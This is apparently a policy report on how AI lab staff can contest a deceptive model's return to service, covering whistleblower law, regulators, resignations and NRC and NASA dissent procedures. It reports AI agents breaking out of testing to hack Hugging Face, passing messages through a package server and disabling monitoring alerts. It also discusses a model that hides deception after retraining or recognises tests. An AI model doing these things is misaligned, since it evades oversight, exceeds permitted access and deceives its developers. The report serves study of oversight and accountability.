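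*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the researcher considered both companies' safety work inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, though he did not accuse either of faking it. He also argued that private companies should not decide on their own whether to build such powerful systems.

Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Unlike Kokotajlo, he gave up shares he had not yet earned, and he kept his equity in OpenAI. The sacrifice still made it harder to dismiss his warning as promotion for Anthropic before it sold shares to the public.

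Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would eventually lead companies to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing their models. He therefore made neither of the objections in the example, that Anthropic had broken a rule or that it should withdraw a particular model. There is no public sign that he first filed a noncompliance report or wrote to a director, and it is hard to see what he would have put in such a report.

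His posts would not count as protected disclosures under SB 53, although many people called him a whistleblower. He addressed them to the public, and he described a danger from the whole industry rather than a specific one from his employer's activities. As a pretraining researcher, he might not have been a covered employee either. He had little need for the law's protection, because he had already resigned and does not appear to have published anything confidential.

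Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic attracted more attention than any other departure. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. Coxon was due to testify in October before the New York City Council, whose speaker had invited AI whistleblowers, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

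Politicians reacted within days, but Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December. The same publicity would have done very little for a researcher who needed a model stopped within a week.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic in early October 2026. He praised his former colleagues but wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". His example was the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

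Robinson's complaint is closer to the example than Coxon's, because he worked on safety and was criticising how OpenAI ran its models. He thought the company's habit of learning by trial and error had become too dangerous, and wanted several layers of protection so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. A company that followed his advice would probably have been slower to restart the July tests. But he did not say he had opposed that restart or any other model's return, and it is not known whether he had raised his concerns through OpenAI's internal channels.

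OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. It had announced much of this before Robinson left. As with Coxon, the law would not have protected the essay as a report, although he could have taken evidence of a legal violation to the Attorney General.

### Whether to leave or stay

On October 8, 2026, the day the three dismissed researchers published their letter, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. In 2024 he had endorsed the Right to Warn letter, whose signatories asked companies to make it safer for staff to speak up.

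The case for leaving is easiest to make for someone like Coxon, whose work makes models more capable. A company that loses such people may progress more slowly, although a large one can often replace them. Someone who leaves can also criticise the company without worrying about her next performance review, and the public has more reason to believe her if speaking has cost her money. Safety staff face the further problem that their presence can reassure customers and officials that a company is careful, even when executives regularly overrule them.

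Someone who wants to contest one model's return has a stronger case for staying. She can see test results, notice when the model misbehaves again, and explain the problem to colleagues who have to work with it. She can also use internal channels closed to outsiders, and may be able to refuse some of the work. If she resigns on the day executives bring the model back, engineers will keep using it, and the company will lose one of the people most likely to catch the model's next deception.

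Staff can also speak out without leaving. The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger said the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, although he believed it was trying its best. Anthropic is not known to have punished him. But a junior researcher might feel less safe saying the same thing, and Hubinger was criticising the state of the field more than any decision by his managers.

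Staff can also act together. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced models, NPR reported. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them worked at OpenAI. A company can replace one researcher much more easily than several hundred, so a joint objection from current staff may influence it more than a single resignation. OpenAI's staff helped bring Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave together, though nobody is known to have organised such a threat over a model's return.

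There is a danger that people will keep finding reasons to stay, because each new decision can look like the one where a careful employee is most needed, and most people would rather not give up a well-paid job. A researcher could guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave, such as executives repeatedly ignoring test results or punishing a colleague for a report. Before that point, she is likely to do more good by objecting from inside. If she reaches it, Bengio's advice becomes much more persuasive.

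### How much credit the departures deserve

Companies have changed their behaviour after several of these departures, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the departures caused the changes. OpenAI's withdrawal of its exit terms is the easiest change to attribute to a departure, because Kokotajlo had refused to accept them and the company acted within about a week of the first article about them.

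It is more doubtful that Coxon influenced the changes of September 2026. On September 12, four days after Coxon resigned, Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In the same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. Coxon's posts had made safety a major public issue, so they may have influenced the timing. But Altman's promise also followed a similar one by Anthropic. METR had published its findings on the Hugging Face attack in late August, and staff had been asking for slower development since July. Anthropic had also said, too early to be responding to Coxon, that it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted.

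OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is even easier to explain, since the model had done badly in the company's own tests. Robinson's resignation cannot have caused the decision, because he announced it several days later. A safety researcher hoping to stop a model would learn more from those tests than from any of the resignations, because decision-makers had the results before the launch.

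## Can a report reach a regulator able to act in time?

The laws that protect a safety researcher's job give her no power over the model. To keep it switched off, she needs an official who will read and understand her report, get the evidence and act. California's Attorney General comes closest among American officials, because he can demand documents and ask a court for an order. But his office sued OpenAI 19 weeks after the company restarted its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, and the agents in those tests had needed about four days to break into Hugging Face.

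### What each recipient can do

| Recipient | Takes reports from individuals | Can assess them | Can demand evidence | Can stop or delay a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Yes | Building expertise | Yes | Through a court |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Yes | Unclear | No clear power | No clear power |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No dedicated channel known | Yes | No | No |
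| Federal Trade Commission | Yes | Some technical staff | Yes | Through a court or a formal order |
| Congress | Yes | Some technical staff | Committees can | Only by passing a law |
| EU AI Office | Yes, anonymously | Yes, with outside experts | Yes | On the European market |

### California's officials

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has been hiring people who could assess a report about a dangerous model. His office was building an AI accountability programme by February 2026, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). A few specialists could tell whether the researcher's suspicion is plausible, but to find out whether retraining had removed a model's deception or hidden it, they would need the test records, access to the model and probably the company's help.

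California Attorney General Rob Bonta's whistleblower hotline serves every industry, and LawAI explains that his staff are supposed to refer calls to the appropriate authority. They have an obvious agency for a report about unsafe scaffolding but not for one about a deceptive model, so a letter addressed to the AI programme would probably reach the right person sooner than a call to the hotline.

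The office can act quickly, as it did in January 2026 when, according to Reuters, it sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualised images made by the company's chatbot, Grok. It can send such a letter without a judge's approval, and a company may comply to avoid a lawsuit. But regulators around the world were already investigating Grok's images, whereas in the example only a few employees have seen the evidence.

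In version two, where the company broke no rule, the office may also doubt its authority. LawAI wrote early in 2026 that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has violated a law. Bonta takes a more ambitious view in his November lawsuit, arguing that OpenAI's practices endanger the public and are therefore a public nuisance, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If the courts accept that argument, the state could act on some dangers without showing that a company had broken a rule about AI. The suit also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, so Bonta's lawyers would already understand why the researcher's evidence matters.

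A regulator that demands evidence may not get it. The California Attorney General's Office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents the company knows about. OpenAI told Associated Press that it has engaged constructively with the office. The state could ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, but that would take more time.

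The Office of Emergency Services is easy to reach but has much less power. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same confidential portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. LawAI found no clear power for the office to make a company change its behaviour. From 2027, the office will publish reports on the incidents, but CalMatters notes that they will not identify the models. Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* suggests that the office could be more useful by telling developers in detail what their risk assessments must contain. That might give a future researcher a specific rule to cite, but it would not help with a model that engineers are already using.

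In September 2026, New York's attorney general also asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Using the portal could be risky for a researcher in San Francisco, because SB 53 would not protect a report to New York that described a danger but no violation.

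### Washington and Brussels

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tests advanced models and probably has the federal staff best able to follow the researcher's argument. It works by agreement with developers and cannot order them to hand over records or withdraw a model. It would help her mainly by giving technical advice to another agency.

The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and take companies to court over unfair or deceptive practices. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports at the end of September that the commission's inquiry into OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate. The commission would be better suited to handle a false public claim about safety testing than a warning about a model that only the company's engineers use. LawAI also found that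 no federal authority had established jurisdiction over the catastrophic risks in SB 53.

The White House has mostly relied on promises. In an accord that OpenAI signed in late September 2026, companies agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that a company under a voluntary system shares only what it wants to. The researcher could quote the accord to her executives, but no agency could enforce it.

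A member of Congress who receives a report can call a chief executive the same day, though the executive does not have to answer. Koch writes that after the Hugging Face attack, members asked OpenAI about other incidents and it refused to tell them. Committees can issue subpoenas, but the majority party usually controls them, and no committee can order a company to switch off a model.

The EU's AI Office has the best combination of powers for a model on sale in Europe. Its anonymous reporting tool is open to anyone with a professional connection to a developer and accepts supporting documents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from the developer, evaluate the model, call for it to be restricted or withdrawn from the market, and fine companies that refuse. These powers over general-purpose models took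 effect in August 2026. They concern the European market, though, so engineers in California could probably keep using a model that the company had stopped selling in Europe.

### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

In 2025 OpenAI made promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware so that they would not oppose its restructuring. These promises may give the two offices more influence over OpenAI than over its rivals. Anthropic is not known to have made similar promises.

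The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but another clause may matter more when a model returns to internal use. In that clause, OpenAI agreed to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The clause describes the committee's role as covering "model development and deployment", which is broader than releases, so an executive would find it harder to argue that the committee has no say over restoring a model for the company's own engineers.

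OpenAI had to give the Attorney General a copy of that contract but has not published it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has monitored the restructuring, points out that outsiders therefore do not know which decisions count as safety and security matters. If executives brought a model back without consulting the committee, an employee could tell the Attorney General's office, whose lawyers could check whether the contract required consultation.

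OpenAI also promised that its directors would consider only the company's mission when dealing with safety and security, and ignore shareholders' financial interests. The directors could breach this promise if they approved the model's return because engineers were losing expensive working hours. But the promise is about directors, so it is less useful if an executive made the decision alone.

Two other provisions of the memorandum don't cover a model's return to service. OpenAI's nonprofit must give the Attorney General at least 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes involving control of the company, its mission, the nonprofit's voting rights or a move out of California. The Attorney General can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the transactions that require this notice.

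OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet the Attorney General's staff quarterly, "and more frequently as needed". If the researcher's report seemed credible, the office could request a meeting that week and ask why the model had been returned to service. OpenAI would not have to change its decision, but executives might hesitate to expand the model's use while the state was asking about it. Either side could take a dispute over what the memorandum required to the San Francisco Superior Court.

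Delaware's conditions mainly concern OpenAI's structure. They require advance notice of significant governance changes and at least two nonprofit directors who are not on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In September 2026, Not For Private Gain criticised OpenAI for not yet naming the second such director. Paul Christiano's appointment that month seems to have met the condition, since he attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

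Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, has given the best evidence that these arrangements can delay a model. He testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up models many other times. He said the company had not pushed back. The public does not know which models these were or what worried the committee. Not For Private Gain also found no sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff to investigate a complaint.

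The Attorney General may be able to help an OpenAI employee most quickly by asking the committee whether it has seen her evidence. The committee can halt a release without a judge, and Kolter would find a question from the state harder to overlook than an email from a researcher he has never met. She should tie her report to a suspected violation of law or a catastrophic danger if she honestly can, because it is unclear whether whistleblower law covers a report that OpenAI broke a promise to the Attorney General.

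### The July restart against the official deadlines

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, 2026. Suppose that same day an employee had used the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires. The table compares what happened with the deadlines that would have applied.

| Event or deadline | Days after the restart |
|---|---|
| Agents connect to the outside internet | Less than 1 |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | About 4 |
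| OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible | 14 |
| Incident report due to the state, for a reportable incident discovered on July 7 | 15 |
| Fifteen state attorneys general have told OpenAI to preserve evidence | 28 |
| First monthly update due to the employee | About 30 |
| California serves a subpoena | About 85 |
| Report due to reach directors | Up to about 90 |
| California sues | 132 |

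All the deadlines fall after the break-in. They limit how long a company can take to file paperwork. A conscientious company would respond sooner, but the law would not have required it to. The 24-hour deadline covers only imminent physical danger.

Officials did not move much faster once they knew about the attack. The 15 attorneys general sent their letter within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). It only told OpenAI to keep evidence, which was a sensible first step because companies routinely delete old records. California did not sue until November 16 (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026), although four months is not slow for a complicated lawsuit.

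An earlier report would have had a better chance of prompting action in time. By June 27, ten days before the restart, responders knew that agents were exchanging messages through the package server. An official who heard about it that weekend could have called OpenAI to ask who was reviewing the agents' behaviour. The call might have achieved nothing, but the company's leaders could have learned about the message board from it before they approved the restart.

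Regulators had more time before the August restart. OpenAI stopped using the main research model on July 25 and restarted its largest training run around August 28, according to Not For Private Gain. In those five weeks, a regulator that already had a good report could have met executives, sent written questions and asked the Safety and Security Committee to review the conditions for resuming.

The researcher in the example should therefore start preparing when the company withdraws the model. If retraining takes six weeks, she can use that time to check whether the company reported the original deception and to propose the tests the model should pass before it returns. If the company missed a legal deadline, she can tell the Attorney General during those weeks and mention that the company will soon decide whether to return the model to service. The office can more easily ignore a warning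 about a decision nobody has made, but it will already know who she is if executives overrule her.

She may also have time after the model returns to service if the company expands access in stages. A report that arrives while 20 engineers are using the model could still influence whether 2,000 get it, or whether the company offers it to customers. By then, the most realistic request is usually to keep the model restricted for a few more weeks while somebody runs a particular test.

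### What a court could order

A court can act within days in an emergency. California judges hear urgent requests on about a day's notice and can issue a temporary order that lasts until both sides present their evidence. The Attorney General could ask for an order that kept a model switched off, cut its access to the internet or required the company to save its logs. The researcher could not normally get such an order herself, because her retaliation lawsuit would be about her job.

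Most of the delay would come before the hearing. State lawyers would have to understand the model, find a law the company was probably breaking, and show that waiting would cause serious harm. They would want a sworn statement from someone who had seen the evidence, which would probably end the researcher's anonymity. The company would reply with its clean test results and a statement from a more senior scientist.

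A judge's decision is much easier if the company skipped a test that the law required. The judge can order the company to run the test before anyone uses the model, which would delay the company by only a few days. Many judges would be reluctant to shut down a model based on one employee's interpretation of its behaviour.

An order also cannot undo what a model has already done. If agents have copied another company's data, or have hidden passwords on an outside server, switching the agents off does not remove the data or passwords. An order that names a single model may miss other models that can use what it left behind, as another model did at OpenAI in July 2026. The state would do better to ask for limits on a kind of activity, such as testing agents on hacking without live monitoring.

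California is taking this broader approach by suing OpenAI over its business practices. The state is also asking the court to make the company give up profits from the practices the state considers dangerous, according to the Associated Press. No court is known to have ordered OpenAI to keep a particular model switched off while the case proceeds.

### Giving officials evidence without taking it

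An employee who sends test results to her personal email gives the company a reason to dismiss her, whatever she planned to do with them. OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 of mishandling sensitive information, and each of them now has to dispute that accusation as well as argue about safety. But if an employee brings no documents, an official may have only her word against the company's.

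She can often get around this by describing the evidence precisely. She could give the name and date of the evaluation, say where the company stores the results and identify who approved the model's return. The Attorney General can then demand those records. The state has complained about the answers it received from OpenAI, so an insider who can tell its lawyers what to ask for could save them months.

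A precise request can reveal who informed the office, though, if only five people know that a test exists. The researcher could ask the office to demand all deception tests run on the model since its withdrawal, which would include the important one without singling it out. The extra reading would slow the lawyers down, but the broader request would hide her identity better than a promise of confidentiality would.

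Outside evaluators could supply much of the same evidence, and they have less to gain from a model's return. Ganz and Koch note that lawmakers cut protection for these organisations from SB 53 at the last minute, and that confidentiality agreements can stop evaluators from warning a regulator. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. An evaluator who shares the researcher's doubts may therefore have to leave the reporting to her.

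### Visas, shares and legal fees

A researcher on an H-1B visa, the usual American work visa for skilled foreigners, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another employer, change her immigration status or leave the country. Retaliation cases take much longer. A temporary court order restoring her job could let her stay, but she would need a lawyer ready to request it almost immediately. She might also have to look for work at her old employer's competitors, which also dislike leaks.

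Unvested shares create a similar problem. An employee usually loses them when her job ends, so dismissal can be very expensive for her even without exit terms like the ones OpenAI abandoned. She also can't choose the date, as she could if she resigned. She might recover some of the value by proving retaliation, but she would have to live without it in the meantime.

The company may also retaliate against a researcher's family. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not protect relatives, although couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. A researcher could have good protection for her own job while her husband, who works for the same company, has none.

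A lawyer can help with most of these problems, but the researcher needs one before she reports. Lawyers sometimes take strong retaliation cases in return for a share of any money recovered, and a court may make the company pay her legal fees if she wins. Neither arrangement covers advice on whether to report, because she doesn't have a retaliation case yet.

### Whether staff expect officials to act

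All the staff who responded to a survey by AIWI, a whistleblower group, were either "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them, according to Ganz and Koch. This is weak evidence about AI staff in general. Ganz and Koch do not say how many people responded, Koch founded AIWI, and people who answer a whistleblower group's survey may be more worried than their colleagues. The survey also predates California's subpoena and lawsuit, which might have changed some minds.

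The result is about trust in government. Very little public data seems to exist on whether staff know how to use their own companies' channels, or would expect a fair hearing if they used them.

Figures from finance suggest that most reports to a regulator produce no visible result. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received more than 18,000 whistleblower tips in its 2023 financial year and gave awards to 68 people. The agency acts on more tips than these figures suggest, because only large penalties lead to awards, and an award may come years after the tip. Many tips are also mistaken or repeat what the agency already knows.

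The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than the Securities and Exchange Commission or the companies' auditors did. But the economists started with frauds that somebody had exposed, so their figures don't measure how many warnings officials ignored. A fraud report can also be useful years later, because investigators can still recover money, whereas a warning about a model's return to service loses much of its value within a week.

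### Legal and technical help for insiders

AIWI and similar charities offer insiders free legal and technical advice, according to Ganz and Koch. The legal advice can cover which official to approach, what to leave out of a report and whether a visa or share agreement creates extra risk. AIWI also helps insiders ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The researcher could ask what evidence would distinguish a model that has stopped deceiving its developer from one that has learned to recognise tests. The answer might strengthen her report or persuade her that the executives were right.

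Neither a charity's technical adviser nor METR is a protected recipient under SB 53, so she should speak to the charity's lawyer first and describe the problem in general terms to anyone else.

Psst, a nonprofit for technology workers, tries to make coming forward safer by letting people store information in an encrypted digital safe. It can look for others with the same concern, so that nobody has to report alone. This would suit a researcher who suspects that her company routinely skips tests and who can wait for a colleague to notice the same thing. If executives plan to bring the model back the next day, she would do better to call a lawyer immediately.

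## How do nuclear regulators and NASA handle overruled engineers?

A safety researcher whose company has broken no rule can often do little more than repeat her argument to people who have already rejected it. Two US government agencies have procedures for overruled experts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, lets its staff ask for an independent review of a technical decision they think is wrong. NASA lets engineers take a disagreement up the chain of command as far as the head of the agency. Objectors at either agency don't have to show that anyone broke a rule, but they can't veto the decision.

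### The NRC's Differing Professional Opinion programme

NRC employees can file a Differing Professional Opinion, or DPO, against any established technical, legal or policy position related to the agency's mission. Under the July 2023 directive (NRC, 2023), an employee should normally try to settle the matter with managers first. If that fails, she fills in a form describing the position she disputes, her own view, the likely consequences if the agency rejects it, and some alternatives. She can prepare the form during working hours. She cannot file anonymously, but a manager may agree to submit the form for her and keep her name from the other participants.

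The official who runs the programme screens the filing and may attempt a quick settlement. If the objection isn't settled at that stage, a panel, normally of three people, reviews it. The employee may suggest members, and the panel should normally include one of them. No member should have authority over her, and as far as possible none should have helped form the disputed position. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with her, interviews whomever it needs to, and writes a report.

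The panel's report is only advice. The head of the office that produced the disputed document usually makes the decision and must send the employee written reasons. The employee can then appeal to the NRC's most senior staff official, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. The appeal was added later, after a special review panel recommended it to the NRC (2002).

When the case closes, the agency posts the file on an internal website. If the employee wants the file made public, managers consider releasing it. Staff who send the commissioners a document connected with a DPO must enclose the file, so the commissioners also receive the objection.

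| Stage | NRC's goal, in business days |
|---|---|
| Screen the filing | 10 |
| Attempt a quick settlement | 10 |
| Appoint the panel | 10 |
| Panel reviews the objection and reports | 75 |
| Office head decides | 30 |
| Employee files an appeal | 15 |
| Senior official or commissioners decide the appeal | 77 |

A case that goes through every stage takes about ten months, and managers can extend the time goals for most stages. The disputed decision stands in the meantime because the directive contains no automatic hold, and the employee must carry out tasks she disagrees with. Managers may act sooner if a filing appears to involve an immediate danger to the public.

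The NRC has a separate Non-Concurrence Process for draft documents. Someone who helped write or review a draft can formally object before it becomes final. According to *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison's 2018 review for the agency, managers are normally expected to evaluate the objection before signing, but they may sign first if they have a "compelling reason". This process comes much closer to a hold than a DPO does, but the objector has to know about the decision before it is final.

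### A reactor with one backup generator

The NRC's handling of the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona shows how an objector can persuade a panel on many points and still lose. An explosion wrecked one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators. The plant's licence allowed the reactor to run for up to 10 days with one generator, but the owner asked for 21 days and then 62, and the NRC approved both requests. Troy Pruett, a senior NRC manager who oversaw inspectors at the plant, filed two DPOs against the approvals.

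According to Lochbaum (2017) in *NRC's Decision Making*, the panel had one member from Pruett's list and three chosen by management. It found that staff had not strictly followed their own guidance, which told them not to review requests for more than 14 days. Staff had also not properly documented how they assessed the chance that the second generator would fail for the same reason as the first. The owner's risk calculation assumed that no other safety equipment would be out of service. Most of the panel nevertheless supported the approvals.

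Lochbaum could not understand how the panel had found so many faults and still disagreed with Pruett. He worked at the time for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the NRC. A badly documented decision can still be safe enough, which may explain the panel's conclusion. But management had chosen three of the four members, which makes a split result harder to trust.

Pruett's objection still had some value. The panel recommended new guidance on running reactors for long periods without safety equipment, and the NRC published the file less than a month after the final decision. But a review on today's timetable would take far longer than the 62 days in dispute, so without a hold, a DPO against a temporary decision can mostly improve only later decisions.

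### How often staff use the programme, and what they fear

NRC staff file fewer than a dozen DPOs a year, according to an estimate in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) based on the numbering of public files. There seems to be no public figure for how many changed a decision. *Stifling Dissent*, a study by the government watchdog group POGO, found few public success stories from dissent channels across the federal government. Many of the people Harrison interviewed thought the NRC should keep its procedures even if they never changed anything, because staff deserve a formal answer. That is a fair reason to have them, but a formal answer alone would not satisfy a researcher who wants a model switched off.

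Fear of punishment probably keeps some objections from reaching the programme. In a 2015 survey, about a third of NRC staff believed that using either procedure harmed a person's career, according to an internal study released with the agency's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). About 62% said they would be willing to use one, and 15% said they would not. Most of those unwilling gave fear of negative consequences as their reason.

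Some of that fear had a basis. In 2010 the agency's inspector general confirmed that several employees had received lower performance ratings immediately after filing a non-concurrence, but could not establish that the filing was the cause. Lochbaum obtained 2016 survey results that the NRC had redacted. Every respondent who had filed a DPO reported a negative consequence, but there may have been only one such person, so the result is weak evidence of how common retaliation was.

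The share of NRC staff who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015. These figures are old, and the agency has since begun rewriting most of its rules. In September 2026, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray asked for every differing professional opinion (DPO) and non-concurrence about the rewrite, in a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published. Written objections can therefore be useful to people outside an agency long after managers have rejected them.

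### What protects workers at the plants

The DPO programme serves the regulator's own employees and contractors, but an AI researcher is more like a power plant engineer, because each works for a company that profits from a dangerous technology.

The main federal protection for plant workers is the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The NRC's study describes protected activity under this law and the Atomic Energy Act as almost anything an employee does to prevent the kinds of harm the two laws address. A worker who turns out to be wrong is still protected, as long as the concern has a reasonable connection to such harm and is not invented or purely speculative. California's SB 53, by contrast, protects a report of danger only if it concerns a risk of catastrophe. A plant worker can also take a concern to the NRC, which has technical staff and can keep a reactor shut.

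The NRC used that power after workers found severe corrosion in the reactor lid at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant in 2002. By late 2003 the owner had replaced the lid and finished the other repairs. The NRC still refused to let the reactor restart because the company had not done enough to restore a proper safety culture, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC*. The case closely parallels a model's return to service because the regulator treated the broken part and the reasons it broke as separate problems. When OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, it had repaired the server but had not corrected the behaviour of the agents that had taken it over.

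### NASA's formal dissent

NASA strengthened its procedures for dissent after the shuttle Columbia broke apart in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged the wing during launch. Engineers had asked for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges to be against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review. Officials called technical authorities, who cover engineering, safety, and health, guide the dissent up the management chain. Their authority is separate from that of project managers, so an engineer has the help of a senior official who is not responsible for keeping the project on schedule.

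NASA tries to keep routine complaints out of its dissent process. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older set of training slides, explains that preferring another option does not count as a dissent, and neither does disliking a decision one can live with. The objector must have a sound rationale and specifically ask for the process. The two sides also prepare the issue together before it goes to the next manager, which may settle the argument and at least gives that manager a clear account of it.

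### The shuttle flight of July 2006

In June 2006 NASA was preparing to launch the shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121. Engineers were worried about the ice-frost ramps, pieces of foam on the fuel tank that could break off and hit the shuttle. They believed no piece would weigh more than about 0.2 pounds, but could not prove it. Spaceflight Now reported that NASA had considered redesigned ramps, but that a large chunk of the new design blew off in a wind tunnel, while the old design shed only a little foam. Managers decided to fly with the old one.

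Bryan O'Connor, NASA's safety chief, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, voted to delay the STS-121 launch until there was a better design. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reports that their supporters included a group of propulsion engineers from three NASA centres who considered the risk unacceptable. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled O'Connor and Scolese.

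Scolese and O'Connor both signed the certificate that cleared the shuttle for flight, but first crossed out the words saying they concurred with the mission. Scolese wrote that he remained "no go" because NASA might lose the vehicle, but that he would not appeal "for this mission" because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, O'Connor wrote a similar note but also stated that he concurred with proceeding. In a joint statement two days after the review (NASA, 2006), they said they wanted to redesign the ramps before the launch but believed the crew could return safely.

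They chose not to appeal because they thought the foam was a greater threat to the shuttle than to its crew. If it damaged Discovery, the crew could wait on the station while NASA launched a second shuttle to collect them. It is also unclear whom they could have appealed to, since Griffin ran the agency.

Griffin answered them publicly and at length. Harwood (2006) reports in *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* that he disputed the rating of the danger as both probable and catastrophic. Griffin also explained that even if he was wrong, debris would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit, where the crew could attempt a repair, wait on the station or be rescued. "I do not see this as being a crew loss situation," he said in *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*.

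Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely. This is weak evidence that Griffin was right, because even a launch with a real chance of disaster will usually succeed. The dissent did not delay the flight, but it made clear that Griffin had accepted the risk against the advice of his two most senior experts, and that their own acceptance depended on the crew having a refuge. Scolese had limited his acceptance to a single mission, so NASA could not treat it as permission for later flights.

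O'Connor and Scolese were among the most senior people at NASA, and the certificate needed their signatures. A junior engineer who crossed out the same words would have taken a greater personal risk and probably attracted less attention. Their closest equivalent at an AI company would be a head of safety.

### What an AI company could copy

A company could begin by attaching any written dissent to the decision to return a model to service. In version two of the example, where no one has broken a rule, the researcher would explain in a page or two why she thinks the retraining hid the deception and what evidence would change her mind. Anyone who later wanted to give the model to more engineers or to customers would have to read it. Staff comments on Anthropic's draft Risk Reports, by contrast, need not concern any particular model's return. The dissent would also be useful evidence if the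 company punished her.

This also requires the company to write down its decision. The NRC accepts a differing professional opinion (DPO) only against a position recorded in a signed and dated document. The public still does not know who approved OpenAI's July restart, and if someone approved it informally during a server repair, an objector would have very little on record to dispute.

The executive should reply in writing and, as Griffin did, explain what would limit the damage if the decision is wrong. For an AI model, the executive might say that the model has no internet access, that a new monitor can stop it, and that engineers can switch back to its predecessor within an hour. The researcher might then record her opposition without appealing, as Scolese did. If the only safeguard is the monitor that the model evaded last time, she has a strong reason to appeal.

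Harrison's review offers some evidence that written answers and openness help. At the US Food and Drug Administration's drug centre, a decision-maker who rejects a recommendation must explain why in a memo. The centre also reported better staff survey results after it made differing opinions more visible. An AI company could show closed cases to all staff with the right security clearance, even if it could not publish them.

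People who did not make the decision should review the objection. An NRC panel considers whether the objector is right, while OpenAI's Compliance team looks mainly at how executives reached the decision. A company could copy the NRC's rule that the objector may nominate a panel member, and use outside evaluators when most of its own experts have worked on the model. In light of the Palo Verde case, it would be sensible for the objector and management to choose one member each, and for those two members to choose the third.

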